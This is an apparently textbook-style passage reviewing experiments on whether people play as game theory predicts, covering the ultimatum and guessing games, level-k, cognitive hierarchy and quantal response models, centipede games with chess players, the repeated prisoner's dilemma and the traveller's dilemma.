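Dembo and colleagues also report that when people know the odds, most of their departures from expected utility come from more basic failures, such as contradicting themselves or accepting a plainly worse gamble. Violations of the independence axiom, which Allais made famous, are small by comparison. This is a problem for most alternatives to expected utility, which relax independence but still assume that people avoid the more basic failures.

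### The ultimatum game

The choices so far affect only the person who makes them. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the players divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing.

If both players care only about money, backward induction predicts that the proposer will offer the smallest positive amount possible and the responder will accept it, since any positive amount is better than nothing. An equal split can also be a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject anything less and the proposer knows it. But a responder who cares only about money would have no reason to reject a low positive offer once it was made.

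*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk summarises the results in *Bargaining experiments*. Proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an equal split. A week later, experienced players offered 32% on average, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

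The high offers alone don't show that proposers care about fairness. If responders would accept $4 out of $10 95% of the time but $1 only 10% of the time, a proposer earns an average of $5.70 by offering $4 and $0.90 by offering $1. Other experiments suggest that fear of rejection explains much of the generosity. When Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick changed the rules so that a rejection cost only the responder, every proposer in the last five rounds made the low offer that the money-only theory predicts.

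Rejections are harder to explain. A responder offered $2 doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, because she is simply choosing between $2 and nothing. If she chooses nothing, she wants something besides her own money. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40–50%, while acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%. Random mistakes might explain some rejections of tiny offers, since those mistakes cost little, but Güth and Kocher think responders turn down substantial offers far too often for mistakes to be the whole explanation.

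These percentages come largely from industrial societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. Falk lists average offers ranging from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village. The Machiguenga rejected only 1 of 21 offers, although most were for a quarter of the money or less. The Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none of 70. But the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected 10 of 25, even though their average offer was 38%. So the money-only theory describes Machiguenga responders quite well and Gnau responders badly, and no single preference for fairness fits both groups.

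### Adding fairness to the utility function

A defender of the first assumption can reply that these people's utility depends on the other player's money as well as their own. Suppose a responder's utility is her own payoff minus α times the amount by which the proposer's payoff exceeds it. Accepting $2 out of $10 then gives her 2 − 6α and rejecting it gives her 0, so she rejects if α is more than 1/3. She accepts $4 unless α is more than 2. If α varies from person to person, this simple function produces roughly the pattern that experimenters see.

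In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether such preferences are consistent by treating the other person's money as a good with a price. Each of 176 students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner under 8 or 11 budgets. In one budget, a token was worth 1 point to the student or 2 to the partner, so the price of giving the partner a point was half a point. In another, a token was worth 3 points to the student or 1 to the partner, which raised the price to 3 points.

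Only 18 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms, and 3 had an efficiency index below 0.95. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed it with 8 budgets and 95% failed with 11. About 23% of the real students kept everything, 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get the most from them. A simple utility function fits the choices of each of these groups exactly. In a further test, some students gave up their own money to reduce their partner's payoff, so consistent preferences about other people can be unkind.

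These results support the claim that generous people can be rational in the thin sense. But the partners were passive, so Andreoni and Miller didn't test whether a responder who rejects an unfair offer is equally consistent. They expect preferences may shift with the rules of the game, the wording and the degree of anonymity, and other experiments suggest this happens. When players bid for their roles at auction and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, offers fell to around a third of the money. When students dividing money with a passive partner knew even the experimenter couldn't see their individual choices, about 70% gave nothing. A utility function defined only over the final division of money wouldn't account for either effect.

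A utility function can always include how people got their roles, who is watching and what the proposer seemed to intend, but each addition makes the theory harder to refute. Crawford and Tian show how quickly this happens with ordinary goods. In their example with two budgets, GARP rules out about 18% of the possible pairs of choices when there are two goods, but only about 5% when there are three. With a fixed number of choices, the share falls towards zero as the number of goods grows.

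We also can't always identify the right utility function from one game. Kirchsteiger (1994) argues in *The role of envy in ultimatum games* that envy could explain the main results without any concern for fairness. A better check is to estimate the function in one experiment and use it to predict behaviour in another. Andreoni and Miller did this with some success. Still, Andreoni warns in *Preferences for Altruism* that carefully designed experiments can always contradict most models of fairness.

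The richer utility function creates another problem for game theory. If players care only about money, both can read the payoffs off the table. Once α matters, the proposer has to guess the responder's α, and Falk suggests that such guesses explain why so many offers fail. Two players can both be rational, and even have common knowledge of their rationality, and still end up with nothing because the proposer guessed wrong.

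Proposers who want only money can still use the theory, provided they base their beliefs about responders on evidence. Given the rejection rates that Güth and Kocher report, these proposers earn the most by offering 40–50%. Güth and Kocher note that some participants reason by backward induction as though responders cared only about money, and that these participants fail to reach an agreement more often than not.

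## How far do people reason about one another's rationality?

Most people who play an unfamiliar game once act as though they had done one or two steps of reasoning about the other players. If rationality were common knowledge, they would often reason much further. Experimenters have measured how many steps people take in many games, but have found it harder to establish why they stop. Some people can't reason any further, while others can but doubt that anyone else will.

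### The guessing game

Rosemarie Nagel published the first experiment on the guessing game in 1995. Students at the University of Bonn, in groups of 15 to 18, each had about five minutes to choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks. Repeatedly eliminating dominated guesses leads to 0, but none of the students chose it. The average guess in the first round was about 37, and guesses clustered near 33 and 22.

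These clusters suggest how the students were thinking. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, and two thirds of that is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22.

Students with five minutes and a small prize may not try very hard. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results of the same contest run by three publications for their readers in 1997. Readers had at least a week to think. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class flights to New York or Chicago, and the other two publications offered several hundred dollars.

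| | Entries | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Financial Times* (UK)** | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| ***Expansión* (Spain)** | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| ***Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany)** | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The guesses again peaked near 33 and 22, but this time they also peaked at the equilibrium (0 or 1, depending on the contest's rules), which about 13% of the readers chose. In groups of game theorists, economists and game-theory students, between 20% and 40% chose it.

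Everyone who chose the equilibrium number, 0, lost. Evidence about other people was more useful than the equilibrium. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said they had tried the game on other people before entering. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all *Spektrum* entrants. One reader ran his own internet contest with 150 players, where the winning number was 14.81. He sent *Spektrum* 14.2 and narrowly lost to 14.7.

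### Three models

The level-k model takes the clusters at face value. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level *k* gives the best response to the action of a level *k* − 1 player:

a(*k*) = BR(a(*k* − 1))

In the guessing game, level-0 players guess 50 on average, so a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. Everyone above level 0 is rational in the thin sense, but a level-2 player believes that all the others are at level 1 and expect everyone else to guess at random. So the model still assumes that most players are rational, but drops the assumption of common belief in rationality.

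Nagel and colleagues estimated the share of players at each level. Among newspaper readers, 11% fitted level 1, 23% level 2 and 12% level 3, while 27% guessed at or near the equilibrium. The other 27% fitted no level and counted as random. Among students in the laboratory, 38% fitted level 1 and none fitted the equilibrium. There was no sign of a fourth level. Readers who got past the second or third step seem to have realised where the reasoning led and gone straight to the equilibrium.

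It's odd for a level-2 player to be sure that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people who reason *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, where τ is the average number of steps:

f(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / *k*!

A player who reasons *k* steps ignores the possibility that anyone else reasons as far, but correctly estimates the relative numbers of those who reason less. She therefore thinks that the share of players at step *h* is

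g(*h*) = f(*h*) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(*k* − 1))

Camerer and colleagues suggest a τ of 1.5 for games in general. This means there are 1.5 times as many one-step players as random ones, so a two-step player thinks 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33.3. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. By the same method, a three-step player guesses 23.9. The average over the whole population is about 33.5, within the range of 20 to 35 that Camerer and colleagues give as typical of experiments.

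The cognitive hierarchy model predicts less well where individual guesses fall. With τ at 1.5, nobody in the model who reasons at all guesses below 22.3, so it does not account for the peak at the equilibrium in the newspaper data. Its advantage over level-k is that players who reason through more steps have more accurate beliefs. In the level-k model, a level-5 player is certain that everyone else is at level 4, although hardly anyone is.

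Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey took a different approach in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium. Their players have accurate beliefs about each other but make errors, and they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability that a player chooses action *a* is

P(*a*) = e^(λu(*a*)) / Σ e^(λu(*b*))

Here u(*a*) is the expected payoff from action *a*, given how the others actually play, and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The number λ measures precision. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always playing a best response.

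Suppose λ is 1 in the café game, where meeting is worth 3 to each person at the first café and 1 at the second. If Ann thought Bob was equally likely to go to either café, her expected payoffs would be 1.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and she would go to the first with probability 0.73. But Bob reasons in the same way, so she should expect him to favour the first café too, which makes it even more attractive to her. Their beliefs and behaviour match only when each goes to the first café about 94% of the time. They then miss each other about 11% of the time.

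This prediction depends on the scale of the payoffs. If we multiply them all by ten, the preferences they represent stay the same, but the model predicts far fewer errors. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, note that this makes sense only if people play differently when more is at stake.

The two approaches relax different assumptions. In a cognitive hierarchy, people who reason at all choose the best response to mistaken beliefs, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they have correct beliefs but make slightly irrational choices.

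### Inability or doubt?

A guess of 22 could come from someone who can't think beyond two steps, or from someone who has worked out that the equilibrium is 0 but expects everyone else to guess about 33. The second person may be perfectly rational.

Nagel and colleagues randomly sampled 50 *Spektrum* readers who had explained their guesses and described the whole process of reasoning down to the equilibrium of 0. Twenty-one of them guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 deliberately guessed higher because they didn't trust others to play the equilibrium. They were right, but most still expected too much of the others. The average guess among all 50 was 6, and the winning number was 14.7. An eighth-grade mathematics class from Göttingen made the same mistake. The pupils discovered that they could keep multiplying by two thirds, argued about how many readers would notice this, and submitted 0.0228623.

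Even a guess of 100 can have a strategic explanation. One entrant to the *Expansión* contest tried to start a chain letter asking people to submit 100, without telling them why. He wanted to raise the average so that he could win with a high number.

Low guesses are ambiguous too. Suppose two players each aim for half of the other's guess, and the lowest guess allowed is 1. The equilibrium is for both to guess 1, but a player who expects a guess of 2 also chooses 1, after a single step of reasoning. In other games, different depths of reasoning always lead to the same action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two people who each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. If a level-0 player claims 6 coins out of 10, a level-1 player claims the remaining 4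 and a level-2 player claims 6 again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

One way to isolate ability is to use a game where beliefs about others don't matter. When only two people play the guessing game for a fixed prize, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 40, for example, the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. Choosing 0 is therefore at least as good as any other guess, whatever the other player does. Camerer and colleagues' model predicts that everyone who reasons at all will choose 0 in this game. They report that people choose it more often with two players than with three, but not nearly as often as the model predicts.

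In a 2020 experiment, Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner had each person play both sides of a two-person guessing game and receive both players' payoffs, which were highest when both guesses were 0. But 69% of people didn't choose 0 for both. They had no opponent whose rationality they could doubt, so they had failed to find the best choice themselves. This is evidence against the first assumption, at least as a description of people facing an unfamiliar puzzle.

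### A fingerprint from many games

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) dealt with the ambiguity of single guesses by giving people a series of two-person guessing games. The permitted range and the target varied from game to game, so each level of reasoning implied its own sequence of guesses. Someone whose guesses keep matching the level-2 sequence is unlikely to be doing so by accident, but may be able to reason further and see no reason to. About 49% of people fitted level 1 and 16% fitted the equilibrium, while only 3% fitted level 3.

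Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used ring games to measure each level of belief separately. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on her own action and Bob's, Bob's on his own and Carol's, Carol's on her own and Dan's, and Dan's on his own and Ann's, but Dan has one action that is best whatever Ann does. The game has two versions that differ only in Dan's payoffs, and the difference changes which of his actions is best.

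Each participant plays every position in both versions. In Dan's position, a rational player will switch actions between the versions. In Carol's position, she will switch if she also believes that Dan is rational. In Bob's position, she must also believe that Carol believes Dan is rational, and Ann's position requires one more level of belief. Kneeland assumes that people ignore changes that are too far round the ring for them to reason about. The position where a person stops responding to the change in Dan's payoffs shows how far her reasoning goes.

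| What the participant's choices indicate | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Is rational | 93% |
| Also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| Also holds the next level of belief, or more | 22% |

The first assumption holds almost completely in this experiment, and most participants also believed that others are rational. But common belief in rationality requires all the higher levels of belief as well, and more than three quarters of the participants fell short by the third level.

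These percentages depend on the assumption that people ignore distant changes, and later evidence casts doubt on it. When Wooyoung Lim and Siyang Xiong gave people two identical ring games, more than three quarters changed at least some of their actions. People who switch for no reason can look as though they are responding to Dan's payoffs.

The choice of game also affects the results. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that it can distort the measured order of rationality enough to invalidate the measurement. In a 2019 experiment by the same group, people's levels in ring games correlated at only 0.10 with their levels in a guessing game. If depth of reasoning is a stable ability, one of these games must be measuring it badly.

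### Playing against robots

Beliefs about the opponents could explain the low correlation. Someone might trust others to find the best action in a small table but not to work through the guessing game. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) tried to remove this influence by telling 293 participants that their opponents were fully rational computer players. Anyone who understood this and could complete the reasoning should have played the equilibrium. For comparison, the same participants played against choices that other people had made earlier. No human opponent gained or lost money in either condition, so generosity couldn't explain the difference between the two.

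The games were ring games and two-person guessing games where payoffs fell steadily with distance from the target. In the ring games, over 97% chose correctly in the position that required no beliefs about anyone else. In the other positions, equilibrium play was 10 to 15 percentage points more common against robots. In the guessing games, 30% reached the highest order of rationality against robots, compared with 16% against the human choices. So doubt about other people seems to have held back roughly one participant in seven.

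Most of the others didn't reach the equilibrium in either condition. Across both games, around 70% stayed below the third order even against robots, which suggests limited ability, though a few may have misunderstood or disbelieved the instructions. Many of them seem to have preferred a safe action. In the hardest position of the ring games, 38% chose the action with the best worst-case payoff in both versions when they faced robots, and 44% did so when they faced human choices. None of the three models includes such players.

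Chen and colleagues conclude that depth of reasoning may be a stable trait once beliefs are controlled for. The evidence is mixed. Against robots, 38% of participants showed the same order of rationality in the ring games and the guessing games, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Against human choices, 41% did, compared with 40% expected by chance. The stability comes largely from participants who could solve all the games. Of the 74 people who reached the highest order in the ring games, 52 also reached it in the guessing games. People at the second order in the ring games mostly dropped to the first.

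Other experiments changed what people knew about their human opponents. Marina Agranov and colleagues matched students with one another, with economics graduate students or with players who chose at random. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta told participants whether their opponents studied humanities or mathematics and science, or how well they had done on a test. David Gill and Victoria Prowse used scores from cognitive tests. In each case, people adjusted their play to how capable they thought the opponent was. A fixed level of reasoning for each person can't explain this, because the same person may reason one step against a weak opponent and three against a strong one.

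Doubt doesn't explain everything, however. Jin (2021) combined ordinary ring games with versions where players move in turn, and found that about half of those who behaved as second- or third-order rational had reached the limit of their reasoning ability. The rest could have reasoned further, so their observed level is only a lower bound on their ability.

### Predicting new choices

A model can fit old data well just because it has many adjustable parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fitted each model to only part of the data from ten sets of experimental results on two-player games, then scored it by the probability it gave to the remaining choices. They compared five behavioural models, including the three above, with one based on Nash equilibrium.

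The behavioural models predicted better than Nash equilibrium. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, was the most accurate of the five. In this model, players reason a limited number of steps and also make errors, which are rarer the more they would reduce the player's payoff. It was clearly ahead on the combined data and the best or nearly the best on each separate set. Since it outperformed models with only one of these features, people probably both have limited foresight and make mistakes, so game theory's assumptions of unlimited reasoning and error-free choice don't quite describe them.

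A model can predict well even when its parameters don't measure what they are supposed to. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that quantal level-k predicted best with parameter values that made little sense as descriptions of how people think. They then built a simpler model, a cognitive hierarchy with errors, which predicted even better.

They also estimated τ for the original cognitive hierarchy model at between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the recommended 1.5. At 0.55, about 58% of players would choose at random, which is hard to reconcile with Kneeland's finding that 93% are rational. The estimate is probably so low because only random players can make mistakes in that model, so any mistake by a player who was reasoning counts as evidence that more players choose at random.

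Equilibrium can still predict well when the assumptions behind it are false. Camerer and colleagues describe a game where players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entry is profitable only if the number of entrants stays within demand. Nash equilibrium predicts that about as many players will enter as the market can hold, and this happens even the first time people play. In the cognitive hierarchy model, this happens because players who reason through more steps enter when they expect too few others to do so and stay out when they expect too many, which offsets the errors of those who reason less. In the guessing game, by contrast, a player who expects high guesses from the others should guess fairly high too, so some players' limited reasoning moves the others' guesses away from equilibrium as well.

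## Do experience and high stakes bring people closer to the theory?

Professional athletes play roughly as Nash equilibrium predicts when they choose where to aim a serve or a penalty kick. But in some other games, experienced players stay far from the equilibrium or even move away from it, and they often earn more as a result. This evidence only partly supports a common defence of game theory, which is that its predictions fail in experiments because the players are usually students who are new to the game and can win only a few dollars. Goeree and Holt (2001) write in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* that most game theorists seem to expect behaviour to reach Nash equilibrium eventually, under the right conditions.

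### Chess players and the centipede game

By backward induction, the first player in a centipede game should take the larger share at once instead of passing and letting the pile of money grow. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) found that only about 5% of first movers did so. They had deliberately chosen a game where they expected equilibrium to predict badly, so the result is a poor guide to how well it predicts play in other games.

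Chess players have long practice in reasoning backwards. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the centipede game, and 69% ended it at the first move, including every Grandmaster. In the laboratory, chess players who faced each other over ten repetitions quickly converged on doing the same, while students who faced other students did not. But when students faced chess players, games ended at the first move ten times as often as in games between students. The students were presumably no better at reasoning backwards, but expected chess players to play differently from other students.

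Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments and got the opposite result. They used these payoffs:

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
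| First player takes at move 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player takes at move 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody takes | $256 | $64 |

Only 3.9% of the first players took the money on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. Those who passed earned an average of $44.85 from this game, instead of the $4 they would have earned by taking immediately.

To find out whether the players could reason backwards, Levitt and colleagues also had them play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because whatever the opponent adds will leave a gap of 1 to 9. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. There is only one prize, so generosity and trust hardly matter. In 57% of pairs, somebody reached 10 and made no mistakes after that.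 When players could add up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them had the first move in the centipede game, and all ten passed. An inability to reason backwards evidently doesn't explain why they passed.

Their beliefs about the opponent give a better explanation. A first player who passes gets $2 if the second player takes, and can otherwise take $16 at the next move. If the second player takes with probability *s*, passing is worth at least 2*s* + 16(1 − *s*), which is more than the $4 from taking immediately as long as *s* is below 6/7. Only about 10% of the games ended at the second move, so passing had a much higher expected payoff than taking. A Grandmaster who was 90% sure that the opponent would take should have taken at the first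 move, and perhaps the Grandmasters in the earlier experiment were that sure.

This could reconcile the two results, but it doesn't explain why similar people in similar settings would have such different expectations. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing in advance to a draw or to share the prize money. One Grandmaster said of his anonymous opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him."

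Beliefs can't explain what happened at the last move, where the second player chooses between $128 and $64. Of those who got that far, 37% passed, which cost them $64 and gave the first player $256. Some may have been returning a favour, and others may have been confused. Whatever their reasons, a first player who knew this figure and cared only about money should have passed at move 5 as well, since passing was worth about $115 on average (0.37 × 256 + 0.63 × 32) and taking was worth only $64.

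### A few altruists are enough

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that players believe there is a small chance their opponent is an altruist. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early, and they become more likely to take as the pile grows.

Rational, selfish players can be willing to pass early in the game even if very few players are altruists. Suppose that in the game above each player has a 5% chance of being an altruist who always passes. At move 5, a selfish first player should pass if the chance that the second player is an altruist is more than 1/7. That chance starts at 1/20. But if selfish second players take 68% of the time at move 4, a second player who passes there is an altruist with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.32), which is about 1/7. The first player is then willing to randomise at move 5, and if she takes often enough, selfish second players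 are willing to randomise at move 4. In this equilibrium, nobody takes at any of the first three moves.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) had already used a similar idea to explain why people cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, even though backward induction implies that both players should defect in every round.

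Now suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability δ that Ann can play only tit for tat, copying his last move. If Ann ever departs from tit for tat, Bob learns that she is an ordinary rational player, and both defect from then on, so she has a reputation to protect. Bob has a reason to cooperate too. Suppose he cooperates until Ann first defects, and the payoffs are the usual ones (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 when only one defects). Compared with mutual defection, he gains 2 a round if she really plays tit for tat and loses at most 1 in total if she doesn't. With *n* rounds left, his expected gain is at least 2δ*n* − 1.

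Ann can share in this gain by imitating tit for tat, because her total then stays close to Bob's. Kreps and colleagues prove that when Bob has just cooperated and *n* rounds remain, cooperating gains her at least 2δ(*n* − 2) − 7 over mutual defection, while defecting gains her at most 3. She will therefore keep playing this way at least as long as more than 2 + 5/δ rounds remain. If δ is 10%, that is 52 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she imitates tit for tat for at least the first 948. The number may be higher, because Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are not tight.

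The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose Bob knows that Ann is an ordinary rational player, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. She then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he benefits. Cooperation until near the end remains rational unless it is common knowledge that Ann isn't a tit-for-tat player. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length also makes cooperation possible.

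Not every kind of doubt has this effect. If Bob is unsure only about Ann's payoffs within a single round, and Bob's own payoffs are common knowledge, both still defect throughout. If each is unsure about the other's payoffs, they can cooperate in equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium without cooperation.

### Learning when to stop cooperating

Experimental results seemed to conflict on whether people learn to defect in this game. As players gained experience, defection began earlier in a 1986 study by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker but later in a 1993 study by James Andreoni and John Miller.

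Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 repeated games with changing partners. They found that beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a plan to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as the partner does too, and then defect. This removes many early defections, so cooperation in the first rounds can rise. Meanwhile, players learn to defect just before their partners do, so the round in which they plan to defect gets earlier.

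In the most cooperative version of the new experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the rest, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. The most common round for cooperation to break down, apart from the first, became about one round earlier every ten games. So experience pushes people toward backward induction, but very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the most cooperative version, the simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds of the final games. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

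People cooperate more in longer games, and researchers have often assumed that this is because reasoning back through many rounds is hard. Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation, that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable without making it riskier. In all four versions of their game, each player got 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 and the partner 22 in the mild versions, compared with 87 and 5 in the harsh versions.

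Suppose a player can either cooperate until the partner defects or always defect, and expects the partner to do one or the other. In the mild four-round version, cooperating earns 4 × 51 = 204 against a cooperator and 22 + 3 × 39 = 139 against a defector. Defecting earns 63 + 3 × 39 = 180 against a cooperator and 4 × 39 = 156 against a defector. Cooperating is better if the chance of meeting a cooperator is more than 17/41, or about 41%. The third column below gives the results of the same calculation for the other versions.

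| Version | Rounds | Chance of a cooperator needed | First-round cooperation in games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 8 | 19% | 88% |
| **Mild** | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| **Harsh** | 8 | 41% | 57% |
| **Harsh** | 4 | 100% | 20% |

Cooperation requires the same confidence in the partner in the two middle versions, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly, even though one game is twice as long as the other. This suggests that people respond to what they could gain and lose, and that the number of steps of backward reasoning matters little. Cooperators also don't seem to be badly mistaken about their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other player to do, and the answers were generally accurate.

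### A bigger prize in matching pennies

Equilibrium makes a strange prediction about games where players need to be unpredictable. Goeree and Holt tested it with a version of matching pennies. At first Ann gets 80 cents when the choices match and 40 when they don't, and Bob gets the reverse. Both should choose each action half the time, and the students came very close, with 48% of those in Ann's position choosing Top. Goeree and Holt then raised one of Ann's prizes from 80 cents to $3.20:

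| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

If Ann plays Top with probability p, Bob expects 40p + 80(1 − p) from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) from Right. He is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so p must still be 1/2. If Bob plays Left with probability q, Ann expects 320q + 40(1 − q) from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q is 1/8. So quadrupling Ann's prize should leave her behaviour unchanged and make Bob play Left only 1/8 of the time.

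Of the students in Bob's position, 84% chose Right, close to the predicted 87.5%. But 96% of those in Ann's position chose Top. When Goeree and Holt instead lowered the prize to 44 cents, only 8% chose Top.

The students who went for the large prize were right to do so. Since 16% of their opponents chose Left, Top was worth 0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40 = 84.8 cents on average and Bottom only 73.6. The opponents who chose Left made the error, because anyone who expected nearly everybody to choose Top should have chosen Right. Those few errors were enough to make the obvious choice the best one, so an adviser who recommended the equilibrium mixture would have cost Ann money.

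Practice doesn't remove the effect. When Jack Ochs had people play a similar game repeatedly, those in Ann's position still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

A footballer taking a penalty faces a similar problem, with far more practice and more at stake. Suppose he scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If the goalkeeper guesses correctly, he scores 70% of the time on his stronger side and 50% on his weaker side. In equilibrium, he aims for the stronger side two thirds of the time, the goalkeeper dives that way just as often, and he scores about 77% of the time on either side. If he scored more often on one side, he would gain by aiming there more. Researchers can therefore look for equilibrium play by comparing success rates, even if they don't know how much each player cares about winning.

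Professional athletes come closer to the equilibrium mixture than people in laboratory games do, according to Foster (2026) in *Do Language Models Mix*. Foster is summing up studies of professional tennis by Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) and of penalty kicks by Pierre-André Chiappori and colleagues (2002) and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003). In the laboratory, the average over many people is often near the equilibrium while individuals depart from it.

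These athletes have both years of practice against opponents who punish any habit they notice and large rewards for winning, so the studies can't separate the effect of experience from that of stakes. The skill may also be tied to the sport. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2007 that soccer players played almost exactly the equilibrium mixture in a laboratory game too. Levitt, List and Reiley tested that claim in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* with students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players, and found that the professionals' skill did not carry over to the laboratory. The chess players who could count back from 100 in tens but not in elevens had similar difficulty transferring a skill.

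### The traveller's dilemma

Experience can also lead people away from the equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, which Basu introduced in 1994, an airline has lost two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller to claim a value from 180 to 300. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds an amount R for the traveller who claimed less and subtracts R for the one who claimed more. If the claims are equal, there is no adjustment.

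If the other traveller claims 300, it is better to claim 299 and collect the reward. If both see this, it is better to claim 298, and so on down to 180. Both claiming 180 is the only Nash equilibrium for any R greater than 1, and 180 is also the only claim that survives repeated elimination of dominated claims. Common knowledge of rationality therefore leads to 180 whether R is large or small.

Goeree and Holt had 50 students play both kinds of game. When R was 180, nearly 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280.

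The size of R determines how much a player loses by trusting the other to claim a high amount. Suppose 80% of people claim 300 and the rest claim 180. With R at 5, a claim of 300 earns 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 175 = 275 on average. A claim of 299 earns about 278, while the equilibrium claim of 180 earns 184. So the students who claimed 300 were playing close to a best response, and the few who followed the theory earned about a third less than they could have. With R at 180, anyone who claims 300 against an opponent who claims 180 gets nothing.

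Monica Capra and colleagues had people repeatedly play a version with claims from 80 to 200, with changing partners. The equilibrium claim was 80. With R at 5, people learned to claim more, and the average rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth and stayed above about 190. With R at 80, people learned to play close to the equilibrium, and claims ended up averaging 81.

### Higher stakes

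Larger sums sometimes bring people closer to the theory. In a three-person centipede game that James Parco, Amnon Rapoport and William Stein ran in 2002, players moved further towards equilibrium over repeated play when the incentives were larger. As the sum in the ultimatum game grows, play also moves towards the prediction for people who care only about money, but does not reach it.

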